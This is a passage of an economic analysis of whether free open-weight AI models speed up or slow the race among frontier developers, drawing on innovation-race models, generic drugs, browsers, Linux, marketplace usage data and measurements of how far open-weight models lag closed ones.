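*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) builds this incentive into a model of a whole economy. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or separated by one or more steps. A firm that does more research is likely to take the next step sooner, but each increase in effort costs more than the last. A follower must draw level before it can lead, either through its own research or by copying, and the paper varies how easy copying is.

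Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, simplified the model so that nobody can be more than one step ahead. A level firm's research effort is then

n = √(h² + 2G) − h

Here n is the average number of steps the firm would achieve per year at that effort, h is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying alone, and G is the gain from getting ahead, as a fraction of the industry's sales. Effort rises with G and falls with h. Free copies may increase effort by making it unprofitable to stay level, which raises G, but they may also reduce it by shortening leads, which raises h.

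The next table uses the 2005 formulas with invented numbers. A leader keeps half the industry's sales as profit and level firms earn nothing, so G is 0.5. The share of time firms are level comes from balancing how often one pulls ahead against how often the follower catches up.

| Copying rate (h) | Level firm's effort (n) | Share of time firms are level | Advances in the best technology per year |
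|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no copying) | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 1 (about once a year) | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 10 (about every five weeks) | 0.05 | 99% | 0.10 |

In every row, easier copying reduces the effort of a firm that is level with its rival. The technology still advances faster with a little copying than with none, because the firms spend more of their time level. A leader in this simplified model does no research, so the frontier doesn't advance until the follower catches up, which happens sooner with copying. When copying is very fast, the firms are nearly always level but have almost no reason to pull ahead.

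The fuller model in Aghion and colleagues' 2000 paper produces the same pattern, even though leaders in it do some research. A little copying usually raises growth, and growth falls to zero as copying becomes instant. But when the two firms' products are close to perfect substitutes, even a little copying can slow growth. Commoditization produces close substitutes, so if free AI models became interchangeable with paid ones, this part of the model would support the calming view.

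Some evidence supports the basic incentive. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to about the median level and then fell. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and other policy changes to isolate the effect of competition. Industries whose firms were nearly level in productivity also patented more, as the model predicts.

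In a much smaller sample that measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant. The study is reasonable evidence that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition. But a thin profit margin is different from a free copy, and the study doesn't test what happens when someone gives the product away.

### How well the models fit AI

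The models assume that firms have a next step to take, since otherwise they would gain nothing by getting ahead, and this is true of frontier developers. Other assumptions fit less well. Each industry in the models has exactly two firms and no one can enter, but there are more than two frontier developers. Followers in the models also have to catch up with the leader before they can overtake it, although Aghion and colleagues say that allowing them a small jump ahead would leave the main results essentially unchanged.

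The assumption that leaders rest when ahead matters more, because much of the extra speed in the table comes from ending those periods of rest. If a developer works as hard when ahead as when level, there are no such periods to end, and copying could speed up the race only by adding a second firm able to push the frontier forward.

Downloading a model doesn't necessarily create such a firm. In these economic models the copier becomes an equal competitor for the next step, but a company that downloads open weights may lack the money or computers to train anything better. The 2000 paper mentions an earlier model closer to this case, by Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in which many small imitators surround one dominant firm. Faster copying sometimes makes the dominant firm innovate faster to escape them. So the incentive to escape can survive even if no imitator could ever take the lead.

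Aghion and colleagues also tried letting a leader hide an innovation so its follower could not learn from the finished product. Leaders at least two steps ahead sometimes hid their innovations, and the main results did not change. An AI developer worried about copying could likewise keep its best model for internal use while continuing its research. Outsiders might then see fewer releases and wrongly conclude that the race had slowed.

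In all these models, innovation is a benefit and no danger grows with speed, so they can show why a firm might hurry but not whether it would take less care.

### More developers and less room for caution

Gan's model does include danger, and under his Proposition 2, adding developers makes each one race harder. In the racing condition given earlier, V = Nr + k(N − 1)p, a new developer raises N. Each developer then accounts for a smaller part of the industry's total danger, so it has less reason to hold back. It also has one more rival from which it can win the prize. The prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value as N rises, but not by enough to cancel the effect of the extra rival.

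| Developers | Hazard that a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With four developers, research reaches the highest share the model allows, and nothing remains for serving customers.

The proposition depends on how the danger is divided among developers. Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger constant at any given research share, so a fourth developer reduces the part that comes from each of the other three. He also considers a fixed danger per developer, so that each newcomer adds to the total. Under his formula, a month's delay must then remove 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four, so the fourth developer slows the others slightly. Total risk still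 rises with each added developer in all the cases he calculated, from one to five, because more companies are doing something dangerous.

It is uncertain how much open weights increase N, the number of racers. In the model, each new developer brings its own full supply of compute and has the same chance of winning as the others. A start-up that downloads a model and adapts it for lawyers is not another racer, but an open-weight developer that trains its own large models may be, particularly if it can build on what others release.

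Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness would bring more competitors close to the frontier. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. A leader with only a small advantage can take fewer precautions.

One way a developer can use a lead to improve safety is to pause. Bostrom imagines that a developer finishes a very capable AI and then needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead will probably be overtaken by someone who skipped it. The other way is to accept a weaker product. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer can use the safe version and stay ahead only while no competitor is close.

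Bostrom adds that a larger group of competitors is more likely to contain at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards. For instance, if each had an independent 10 percent chance of being that reckless, the chance of having at least one reckless competitor would be 27 percent in a group of three and 65 percent in a group of ten. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint. Because safety researchers already publish much of their work, he expects further openness to speed up other AI research more than safety research.

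On this argument, a cautious leader might lose the time it would have spent on safety even if no one's desire to win increased. However, Bostrom defines openness broadly, to include the prompt release of all relevant code and the free publication of algorithms and insights. An open-weight release that keeps the training methods private would therefore narrow a lead by less. The argument also assumes that a leader with time to spare would spend it on safety.

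### What the calming view can answer

Supporters of the calming view can welcome the shift of profits to complements. If developers earned their money from services that work with any good model, they could share the cost of a common one, as Google and Amazon share the cost of maintaining Linux. Taboga's history shows that software companies kept making money after free software spread, and a company can do that without hurrying. His second qualification also supports the calming view, because a developer that depends mainly on selling its model could have less money for the next one.

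Gan's own Proposition 3 also supports a reply to his argument. If everyone publishes every finding at once, the same developers slow to the coordinated pace, however many there are. More rivals speed up the race only while each keeps its own frontier private. Current open-weight releases fall somewhere between full publication and private frontiers.

Bostrom's argument is harder to answer, but he supplies part of a reply. Even when algorithms are public, a leader with far more computing power than its rivals could keep enough of a lead to pause. He also expects openness to make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. A developer that expected to share in those benefits even if it lost the race would have less to fear from having only a small lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model has the same trade-off between lead and stakes.

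The strongest argument for the calming view against the step-by-step models is the speed of copying. In those models, very fast copying removes the incentive to innovate, and in the worked example a lead of less than ten months is short enough to weaken it. The incentive to escape competition also disappears if the product cannot be improved. A company whose customers are satisfied with the existing version cannot win them back from a free copy by developing a better one.

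## Whether the copied product stands still

A pill can hardly be improved, because altering the molecule would create a new drug that needs its own approval. The old pill would stay the same, so a generic that matches it today will still match it in twenty years. By contrast, a free AI model usually matches a closed one only after the frontier has advanced. A free copy takes profit from the version it copies, so its effect on a race depends partly on whether customers still want that version.

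### What a copy has to match

According to FDA's *What Makes a Generic the Same as a Brand-Name Drug?*, a generic must, among other requirements, have the same active ingredient, dose and approved uses as the brand, except uses still under patent or exclusivity, and must keep working until its expiry date. All the requirements compare the generic with one product that doesn't change, so a company that has met them has no more catching up to do.

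Operating systems change more than pills do, but by 1991 the basic design of Unix had settled. A program gets services from an operating system, such as opening or renaming a file, through a fixed set of requests. In 1988 the IEEE, an engineers' association, published POSIX, a standard that sets out which requests a Unix-like system should accept and what each should do. Anyone could write new code that behaved the same way without seeing AT&T's code. Linux is meant to comply with POSIX and a related standard, according to the project's page *About Linux Kernel*.

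*Linux's History* (Torvalds, 1992) collects Torvalds's early messages about the project. In July 1991 he asked other programmers where he could find the POSIX standard. In August he wrote that it cost money, so he would start by imitating Minix, a small Unix-like system he already used. In December his version still lacked symbolic links, named pipes and the usual system call for renaming files. It had all three by the following July. He could add the missing features one by one because Unix had already defined them.

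No comparable document defines what a frontier AI model must do. A follower can try to match the test scores of a closed model already on sale, but those scores show where the frontier was when that model was released. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 when it came out in November 2025, slightly above the 142 of OpenAI's o1, which had led in December 2024. Twelve days after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. Customers could now download a model as good as o1, but they still had to pay for a closed model if they wanted the best one.

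### Drug research after generics arrive

A drug stops changing, but the company that developed it usually has other research under way. *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) examines what happens to that research when generics spread, using data on US drug sales and development from 1998 to 2010.

The study divides medicines into 126 therapeutic markets, such as diuretics or beta blockers. For each company, market and year, it counts the compounds that entered either laboratory and animal testing or the first small trials in people. It then compares that count with the generics' share, a year earlier, of the combined sales of generics and the company's own brands. If a company sold 40 million doses of its brands and generic makers sold 60 million, the generic share was 60 percent.

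When the generic share of a market rose by a tenth, for instance from 50 to 55 percent, companies started about 6.7 percent fewer compounds in that market. They also started 6 percent fewer of the most novel compounds, so they were not just dropping minor variations on existing drugs.

Cause and effect could run the other way. If a company's researchers run out of ideas, it launches few new drugs, its old patents expire and the generic share rises, even if generics have no effect on research. Branstetter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for each company's recent launches, trials and failures, and for the amount of relevant published science. They also used challenges to originators' patents, which rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010. Court rulings and policy changes drove much of that rise, so it probably had little to do with how well any one company's research was going.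 The estimated fall was about 3 to 14 percent, depending on the method.

Two further checks support the idea that generics caused the fall. Generics had no significant effect on compounds in later-stage trials, which companies are reluctant to abandon after spending so much on them. They also had no significant effect on research into drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors hesitate to switch a patient who is doing well.

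Across a whole market, however, the same rise in generics reduced early-stage research by only about 1.1 percent, and the statistical evidence for that reduction was weak. Companies with the best record of launching drugs in a market hardly cut back there. Total early-stage research across all markets rose over the period. Companies shifted towards markets with fewer generics and, within a market, towards biological medicines, whose copies then had no short approval route in the United States.

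Drug companies moved their research to diseases and kinds of medicine that copies had not reached. For an AI developer whose current model has a free equivalent, the most obvious product without one is the next model. If AI developers respond as drug companies did, free copies will push them towards the frontier. The comparison is loose, since a drug company has many separate markets to choose from and an AI developer could instead invest in services built on existing models.

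Copies may also lead a drug's originator to bring finished products to market sooner. Chu, Dasgupta and Ma (2025), in *Cannibalization, Competition, and New Product Introductions*, studied drugs whose patents a generic company challenged between 2010 and 2019. They compared each with three similar drugs, from other companies, that had not yet faced a challenge. After a challenge, the originator was 2.9 percentage points more likely to launch a new product in any given quarter, an increase of about two fifths over the usual rate of 7.1 percent. Most of the extra launches were in the same field as the threatened drug.

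The originators responded to the challenges by launching drugs that they would otherwise have held back. They were not finishing their research any faster, since the challenges did not affect when new drugs won approval. In the study's sample, the median gap between approval and the first recorded sales was a year. Chu and colleagues explain that a new drug takes sales from the company's own older one. Once a generic threatens those sales anyway, the company has less to lose by launching the replacement.

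An AI developer with a finished model in reserve might also hurry to release it when a free rival appears. But the drug companies hurried only after the FDA had judged their new products safe and effective. AI developers generally need no such approval, so if they release a model early, they may also cut testing short.

### Why browser development stopped and restarted

Browsers seem to fit the calming view better, because development of the leading product stalled. Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer between 1995 and August 2001, then none until October 2006. In between, it fixed security faults and added a pop-up blocker in 2004. But for five years most people used a browser without tabs, which competing browsers had.

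The dates don't fit the idea that free browsers caused the pause. Both browsers were free by January 1998, but Microsoft kept releasing major versions until 2001. By then, the competition had weakened. AOL bought Netscape in 1999, and by about 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the market.

Browser development picked up again after new rivals appeared. Mozilla, the project that grew out of Netscape's published code, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, and three months later Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7. Google released Chrome in September 2008, and from 2010 it brought out a new version about every six weeks.

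| Period | Price | Main rivals to Internet Explorer | New major versions of Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to August 2001 | Internet Explorer free; Navigator free from January 1998 | Navigator | 6 |
| September 2001 to September 2006 | Free | None of any size until Firefox in late 2004 | 0 |
| October 2006 to 2013 | Free | Firefox, then Chrome as well | 5 |

Browsers were free both during the pause and after it, so one company's victory explains the pause better than free copies do. Other things probably contributed. Microsoft had tied its next browser to the next version of Windows, which ran years late, and it had moved many engineers to security work. It also had a commercial reason to leave the browser alone, because programs that ran well in a browser would make Windows less necessary.

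A company that wins a market doesn't always stop improving its product, however. Chrome has had more than half of the browser market for years, and Google still updates it every few weeks. Google makes its money from searches and advertising on the web, so it gains when browsers improve. In 2001, Microsoft had no strong rival and little to gain from a better browser.

Competition in AI would calm down in the same way only if one developer got far ahead of the others and then lost interest in improving its model. Free copies make such a lead less likely because they help weaker companies stay in the market.

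### Who kept paying for Linux

Linux never had such a pause. Since the mid-2000s its developers have released a new kernel version roughly every nine or ten weeks. Volunteers wrote much of the early code, but companies later employed most of the main contributors. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year, and Intel, Red Hat and Google have paid staff to work on the kernel.

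These companies earn their money from other things, as Spolsky's argument about complements predicts. Intel wants Linux to run well on each new processor because many of its server-chip customers use Linux. Red Hat sells support, and Google runs its own services on Linux. Contributing improvements to the shared version also saves work, because a company that keeps a change private has to fit it into each new release itself.

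The licence limits private advantages too. Anyone who distributes a modified kernel must offer the recipients its source code, so a company that sells a better version cannot keep the improvement from its competitors for long. A company that runs a modified kernel only on its own servers can keep the changes private, but contributors still share most of the frontier, much as developers do in Gan's model when everyone publishes every finding immediately.

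Of the three precedents, Linux best supports a modest version of the calming view. Development continued quickly, but companies had little to gain from having the best kernel, and those that competed fiercely elsewhere worked on it together. Some older competitors gave up. Silicon Graphics, for example, stopped producing its own version of Unix in 2006.

Frontier AI lacks both conditions that made this possible. The leading developers still sell access to their own models, so a better model brings in customers directly. Open-weight licences generally let a company improve the model and keep the result to itself.

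### AI progress sped up as free models spread

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to December 2025 as in the two years before, with the change coming in about April 2024. The best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 127 in April 2024, or about 8 points a year. It then reached 154 by November 2025, a rise of nearly 17 points a year.

A second measure, the time horizon, also began growing faster, though the change was smaller and came a little later. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Growth in time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also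 relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts.

Free models were already common by then. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and the French company Mistral had released several models. If the mere existence of free models were going to slow the frontier, some sign of it should have appeared in 2024. But those early models were well behind the closed ones. The first to alarm investors, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025, so the acceleration cannot have been a reaction to it.

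Faster progress also doesn't prove that developers were racing harder, because a new training method could speed up even a developer with no rivals. The ECI measures only what models can do, so it can't show how carefully anyone tested them.

### Whether buyers accept last season's model

A moving frontier protects the leaders' profits only if customers pay to keep up with it. Some evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, reports that closed models had about 80 percent of usage there and 96 percent of revenue. Closed models thus handled about four times as many tokens as open ones and earned about 24 times as much, so they cost about six times as much per token.

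Taboga dates these figures to May to September 2025 and also quotes average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. That ratio, about eight, may differ from the earlier one because the averages weight the models differently. By either ratio, customers paid a large premium for closed models, even though open models typically reached at least 90 percent of their test scores.

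They did not pay it only for better performance. Nagle found that developers often stayed with a closed model even when an open one scored higher and cost less. He suggests several reasons:

- They had built their software around one model's habits, and changing it would take work.
- They trusted a well-known supplier.
- They had not heard of the newest open models.
- They wanted contractual assurances that came only with a closed model, or were wary of Chinese ones.

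He compares this with the 1990s, when cautious companies bought Microsoft's products instead of using free software. He estimates that customers worldwide would save $24.8 billion a year, about 70 percent of what they spend on running models, if they chose models purely on price and test scores.

That figure probably overstates the waste. Test scores are averages, and a customer whose work depends on what open models do badly has good reason to pay more. Contracts and reliability also have some value.

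The reason customers pay the premium matters more to racing than its size. Customers who insist on the most capable model reward whichever developer releases it first, while those who stay because switching is a nuisance would probably keep paying even if the developer released its next model six months late. Nagle does not estimate how much of the premium each reason explains, so the 2025 figures cannot show how strongly the market rewarded speed.

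Buyers' habits then changed quickly. Taboga estimated OpenRouter's weekly traffic at three dates, separating out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column shows the remainder, which covers open models and other companies' closed models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US developers | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
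| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four developers' share fell from 62 to 23 percent, with almost all of the fall coming in the first half of 2026. In those six months their volume nearly tripled, but the volume of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. The 80 percent figure for closed models isn't comparable with the 23 percent because it includes closed models from other companies.

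Many buyers accept a model somewhat behind the best. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. One programmer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

But the four leading developers' volume on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. They may also have kept most of the spending. If their models still cost six times as much per token as everything else, their 23 percent of the tokens would have accounted for about 64 percent of spending. This is only an illustration, since the price gap has probably changed.

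Prices in July 2026 suggest that models near the frontier were still expensive, even when they were open-weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs each one through the same set of tests. Taboga reports that this cost $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2,437 with Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3. The same tests cost only $712 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until K3 appeared, and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model. So a buyer could save about 80 percent by accepting a slightly weaker model, open or closed, but only 29 percent by choosing K3.

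### Why one marketplace is a partial sample

According to Nagle, OpenRouter handles nearly 1 percent of the world's spending on language models that companies connect to their own software. Its figures leave out people who subscribe to a chatbot and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably understate the use of closed models. They also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, which understates the use of open-weight models.

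OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. They probably respond to prices faster than a bank or a hospital would. A few large applications could noticeably shift the weekly shares on a marketplace of this size by switching models. The July 2026 week began four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and many developers may only have been trying it out.

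Counting tokens adds another distortion, because models differ in how much text they produce for the same job. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. A customer who switched from a typical model to K3 could double their recorded usage without getting any more work done. The shift towards cheaper models on OpenRouter is too large for this alone to explain, but the whole market may not have moved as far.

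### If progress slows

Free models trail the frontier partly because the frontier keeps moving, and it may not always move so fast. If free models stay a fixed time behind, then

gap in capability = speed of progress × lag

If free models lag the best models by half a year, they are 8.5 points behind when the best ECI score rises by 17 points a year. At the earlier pace of 8 points a year, they would be 4 points behind. If the best score stopped rising, free models would catch up within six months and stay level, as a generic drug does, without having to copy any faster.

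Developers would then have trouble charging much more than the cost of serving the model, except for extras such as support and reliability, and would find it harder to recover the cost of training. This would repeat the pattern seen in drugs, but the copies would arrive much sooner.

It could also return for some tasks while the frontier continues to advance. Once a free model can reliably sort customers' emails, a more capable model is worth nothing extra for that job, and the business goes to whoever serves the free model most cheaply. A company that wants a model to do a month-long programming project may still pay a great deal for a better one. The incentive to race then depends on how much customers spend on tasks that free models cannot yet do well.

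That spending can grow even as free models take over one task after another, because better models also create new uses. The OpenRouter figures are consistent with this, since the four leading developers lost most of their share but sold far more than before.

If the old pattern returned because progress had slowed, free copies would not have caused the slowdown. The slowdown would have come first, as in InfoWorld's second account of Linux, in which the product stopped offering an advantage before the free version won. Copies could still help prolong the slowdown, because developers earning little from current models would have less money to spend on finding a way to restart progress.

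## How long a lead lasts

Generic drugs arrive about 14 years after the original. Open-weight models gain a capability within months of its first appearance in a closed model. This lag is much closer to the immediate copying that the calming view depends on.

### Measuring the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at four months, using data from 1 January to 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. It then looked back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The time since that date is that day's lag.

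For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an Epoch AI score of 151.6. It beat GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results come in, so they can shift slightly. On a simple comparison of scores, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears, so without one it would have exceeded six months by 28 May.

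Epoch AI's main estimate favors open-weight models more than this simple comparison does. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch's researchers recalculated them many times, each time from a random sample of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If its actual score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

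The average capability gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has recently advanced by nearly 17 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes almost six months. The size of the gap therefore fits the stricter estimate better.

An earlier study by Epoch AI, published in October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. It covered nearly three years, from January 2023, while the newer study covered five months. Because the periods are so unequal, the one-month difference between the two lag estimates is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

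Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, and a model without enough public test results gets no ECI score.

### Why other measures disagree

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it included private tests. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine tests it had chosen before seeing the results. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models released only two months before it.

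The difference may have come from the choice of tests. V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on a public set of software repairs (74 percent to 79 percent) and by 16 points on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (44 percent to 60 percent).

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in cyberattack skills using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it matched only a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

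The longer lag on the simulated attack could mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work, or that GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for one particular step. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The next table compares estimates for the same two models. The first row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score similar in purpose to the ECI. The GLM-5.2 figure in the second row comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

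| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's mix of public and private tests | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attack | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |

Some of this disagreement comes from timing. The Artificial Analysis figures measure the lag on the day a new open-weight model sets a record, when the lag is shortest, whereas Epoch AI's average also includes the days before the next release. But the choice of tests must matter too, because CAISI and AISI also measured the lag from each model's release and mostly found longer lags.

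Sources disagree most about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Those two models had come out only 37 and 7 days before K3, according to scaling01's post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which disputes that K3 had really caught up.

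In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers found K3 well behind the best American models in cyberattacks. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test, the best models took full control of a program in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 did so in none. K3 still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

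A similar lag persisted into the autumn. Barry reported in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, had matched the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

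A single average therefore hides differences that matter to profits. A company selling website design might face a free equivalent within weeks, while one selling security testing might not face one for half a year or more.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between closed and open models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. They divide the history into three eras: making models larger, training them to reason, and training them to act as agents. In the reasoning era, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. In the agent era, it took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on which closed model is the starting point.

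They conclude that the catch-up time roughly halves with each era, but they studied only three eras, too few to establish a trend, and chose different tests for each. Their measure also stops once an open-weight model matches the model that began the era, by which time the frontier has usually moved on. Some earlier results looked much less favourable to open-weight models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 post about a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that no open-weight model had matched OpenAI's o1 line after 11 months.

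Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much a forecast can depend on the measure. In June he extended the trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding.

On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. This lag of three to six months is close to what Epoch AI found in May.

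All these measurements start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer had it privately. Cloutier and colleagues say GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag gives almost eight months between the developer's first use of a capability and the first free copy.

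### What four months means

Time horizons give a more concrete idea of a four-month lag. METR reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. A follower four months behind would then handle tasks

2^(−4/3.6) = 0.46

times as long as the leader's. If the leader can do a task that takes a skilled person 20 hours, the follower can do one that takes about nine.

This combines two measures, because the four-month lag comes from the ECI and the doubling time from METR's tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating the lag from METR's data alone. It finds that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months and that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

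The two results differ mainly because Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. METR (2026) found a similar doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 on an earlier set of tasks. At that rate, a follower four months behind would have a time horizon 60 percent as long as the leader's. If the newer, faster pace is right, the same lag in months has become a larger disadvantage.

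Gan's contest function gives a rough idea of what such a lead does for a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. Against two level rivals, with Gan's sensitivity of 0.075 a month, the chances are:

| Lead | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 1 month | 35% |
| 4 months | 40% |
| 12 months | 55% |

A four-month lead is worth having, but it leaves a 60 percent chance that someone else wins. That chance depends heavily on the sensitivity. If it were 0.5 a month instead of Gan's 0.075, the leader would win 79 percent of the time.

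### A lead that has to be won again

A short lag before a free copy arrives reduces the reward for each advance, but a developer must then advance more often to stay ahead. Suppose a lead brings in an extra $2 billion a month and each advance costs $3 billion. The extra income stops when a free copy arrives and resumes when the developer makes another advance. The table shows the cost of staying ahead for a year.

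| How long each lead lasts | Steps needed in a year | Cost | Income from being ahead | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | $3 billion | $24 billion | $21 billion |
| 4 months | 3 | $9 billion | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| 2 months | 6 | $18 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| 1 month | 12 | $36 billion | $24 billion | −$12 billion |

A lead of four months earns $8 billion, well above the $3 billion cost of the step that wins it, but the developer has to win a new lead three times a year. If the lag shortens to two months, the developer earns less from each step and has to work faster. Below a month and a half, a step no longer repays its cost, and the race for profit stops. At one month, for example, a step earns only $2 billion.

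So shortening the lag from a year to a few months could speed up a race, even though shortening it further would end the race. Going by the available measurements, open-weight models still lag far enough behind for a lead to be profitable, if these invented figures are anything like the real ones.

The turning point also depends on how many developers pay for each step. If two equally good developers each spend $3 billion and only one gets the four-month lead, each earns $4 billion on average, so both have reason to continue. With three developers, the average falls to about $2.7 billion, which is less than the cost. One should then drop out, unless it can find a cheaper step or an investor willing to bear the loss.

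A drug company may race hard to be first, because a small lead in the laboratory can secure more than a decade of legal exclusivity. During that time it can keep selling the same pill after paying for the research once, whereas a frontier AI developer has to replace its model every few months.

Release dates are consistent with this. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. But each release may have been a smaller improvement, and the two companies were also responding to each other.

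A closed developer often loses its lead to another closed developer before an open-weight model catches up. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 on 5 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 two weeks after that. These differences are well within the margin of error. An open-weight model that arrives four months later is too late to end the lead, but it can still take away the prices that the closed developers as a group could charge for that level of capability.

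The example has two other limits. Income would not stop as soon as a free equivalent appeared, because many customers stay with the closed model, as Nagle found on OpenRouter. Developers can also keep some of the benefit of an advance by using the new model in their own work.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Even a short lead could be valuable if a better model helps its developer build the next one, because the developer then gains from being ahead without selling anything. A free copy that removes the sales revenue doesn't undo the research the developer has already done with the model.

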